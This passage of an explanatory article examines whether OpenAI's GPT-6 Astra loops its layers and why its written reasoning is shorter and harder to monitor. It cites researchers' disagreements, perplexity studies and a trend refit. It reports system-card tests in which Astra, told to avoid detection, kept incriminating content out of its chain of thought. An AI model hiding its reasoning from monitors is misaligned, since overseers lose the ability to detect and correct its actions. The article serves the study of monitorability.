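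Pachocki's figure can't be used to tell whether Astra loops, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, uses the figure to guess that Astra loops three to four times. The post assumes that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but at least half as deep. At half the depth, four loops would reach the upper limit of twice GPT-4's depth.

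The figure is more useful as a limit on what Astra can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but if it were 100 layers, Astra's would be at most 200. If each dependent step took three layers, Astra could do at most 66 steps in one forward pass, against 33 for GPT-4. With 2,000 reasoning tokens, Astra could run up to 400,000 layers in sequence. A problem with a long chain of steps would therefore still need written reasoning, and Hashim reads the figure the same way.

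The comparison also leaves out Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To explain why Astra writes less than Sol, we would need to know how much deeper it is than Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Pachocki's statement would be true of both, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

### Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less able to tell what the model is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, so the finding is weaker evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

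OpenAI's launch page gives two causes: Astra has more control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks, and it can solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, it still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needs. OpenAI doesn't mention the architecture in either explanation, and a model could need fewer written steps because it makes fewer mistakes or because it does more in each forward pass.

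Shorter reasoning could lower monitorability in any model. In December 2025, OpenAI found that monitoring works better when models write longer chains of thought. A new model that writes less would probably do worse on monitorability tests even if its layers worked exactly as before.

### Greenblatt's alarm and Raschka's reply

Greenblatt, whose filler experiments appear earlier, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Once one leading company uses looping, others may follow and add more loops, until most of the reasoning happens where nobody can read it. Pachocki's limit on Astra's depth doesn't resolve this worry, because it doesn't cover later models.

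Raschka doubts that looping contributes much to hiding the chain of thought. A more capable model needs less scratch work because it gets more right the first time and backtracks less. In his main example, from OpenAI's previous generation, the small GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol at similar performance. Few people would conclude that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna, so he sees no reason to conclude from a token count that Astra is much less interpretable.

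The Luna and Sol comparison shows convincingly that shorter reasoning is not evidence of looping. It shows less convincingly that no computation has moved out of the written reasoning. Sol is the bigger model, so it may write less partly because it does more in each forward pass. Raschka wrote in his first reply to the report that if a looped model writes fewer reasoning tokens, more of its computation happens in activations that nobody can read as text, and that scaling up from Luna to Sol has the same effect. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about whether it is a new problem.

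On the benchmark charts that Raschka discusses, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, but not always at the same effort level. Willison's drawing test, in which Astra used far fewer tokens at every effort level, is a weaker guide than the benchmarks.

### Perplexity and answers without reasoning

Pachocki had said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

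The last of these is the one that affects token counts, and researchers can study it through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers measure perplexity on the base model, which has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions and reason. Comparing models that split text into different tokens requires a common unit, such as perplexity per character, because small pieces of words are easier to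 predict than whole words.

A model with lower perplexity should plausibly also give better answers without reasoning. In pretraining, a model has one forward pass to predict each token, and a lot of text gives results without showing the steps. If a sentence lists three prices and then states the total, a model that can add them within a forward pass will give the right number a higher probability. Some of the improvement in perplexity therefore comes from the same ability that a no-reasoning baseline measures.

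Wang, Low and colleagues examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. They used two indirect measures: a model's capability without a chain of thought, and its ability to control what its chain of thought contains. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved capability without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over its contents. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

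Pachocki is a co-author, and the result qualifies his earlier statement. Monitoring may well be getting harder for reasons other than architecture, but OpenAI now lists architecture among the causes.

### Refitting the trend without Astra

In a reanalysis published on LessWrong on December 5, 2026, draganover argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without a chain of thought, and that architectural changes can increase it further.

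The post measures this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can do without written reasoning. According to Barlark's summary, the post puts the horizon of an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. If the trend holds, the horizon would reach an hour in 2027. Greenblatt's earlier figure of three to four minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from different tasks, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the rate of progress.

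A further check measured the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on one alignment team's code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a good choice because the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. But newer models tend to have lower perplexity, more parameters and better post-training, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the improvement comes from perplexity itself.

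OpenAI's trend line includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the model look typical. When draganover left Astra out of the fit, the model was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark and about 8 above it on another.

An invented example shows how one model can look both typical and exceptional. Each model here has a better perplexity than the one before by the same amount, and the fifth has a new architecture:

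| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without reasoning | 12 | 18 | 32 | 38 | 60 |

A line fitted to all five models predicts 55.2 for model 5, which scores 4.8 points higher, or about one standard deviation of the scatter. A line fitted to only the first four predicts 48, which makes the gap 12 points, or 4.7 standard deviations. Including model 5 shrinks the gap because model 5 is at the end of the range and pulls the line up towards its own score. It also increases the scatter, which makes the gap smaller when measured in standard deviations.

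draganover was right to leave the new design out of the fit when testing whether it departs from the trend. However, the number of standard deviations can easily make a departure look more certain than it is. In the example, four models determine the line only roughly, and its prediction for the fifth has a standard error of 4 points. With so few models, a gap of 12 points or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. How much this affects the 6.6 figure depends on how many models are in the real fit and how far Astra's perplexity is from theirs.

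The refit is still the best evidence that Astra does more without written reasoning than its perplexity would predict. Looping should have this effect, but better training data or better post-training could too, and the fit can't separate these causes. Astra's reasoning is therefore probably shorter partly because the model does more work per forward pass. Fewer mistakes probably also help shorten it, since Astra is a much stronger model than Sol, but the published results don't show how much each factor contributes.

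### What this means for token counts

A reasoning-token count remains a good measure of what the user pays and how long they wait, but it is a poor way to compare how much reasoning two different models did. A 22-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens and a looped model that runs its 22 layers twice per token and writes 500 tokens both run a layer 22,000 times. If the layers are the same size, they do roughly the same amount of computation, even though the looped model's token count is half as large.

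Even a cost comparison requires the price per token as well as the token count. Willison lists Astra's output at $50 per million tokens and Sol's at $30, so Astra's output costs less only when Astra writes fewer than 60% as many tokens as Sol.

If the link with perplexity holds, token counts should fall from one generation to the next even without looping, because each forward pass can do more. Suppose a problem has 20 dependent steps. A model that can do two steps per pass has to write down about ten results, and one that can do four has to write down about five. Both work through all 20 steps, so a benchmark report would be wrong to describe the second model as reasoning half as much.

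The effect should be largest on short questions. A model with a no-reasoning horizon of 25 minutes can often answer a question that takes a person two minutes without writing anything, so any reasoning it writes may reflect its training or effort setting more than what the question requires. On tasks that take a person several hours, the same model still has to write out intermediate results, and a drop in tokens is more likely to come from fewer mistakes or terser notes. Testers comparing how efficiently two models reason should therefore use long tasks, and report each model's no-reasoning score next to its token count where the API allows it. For models like Astra, only the developer can supply that score. draganover asks the leading companies to publish how their models' no-reasoning horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done.
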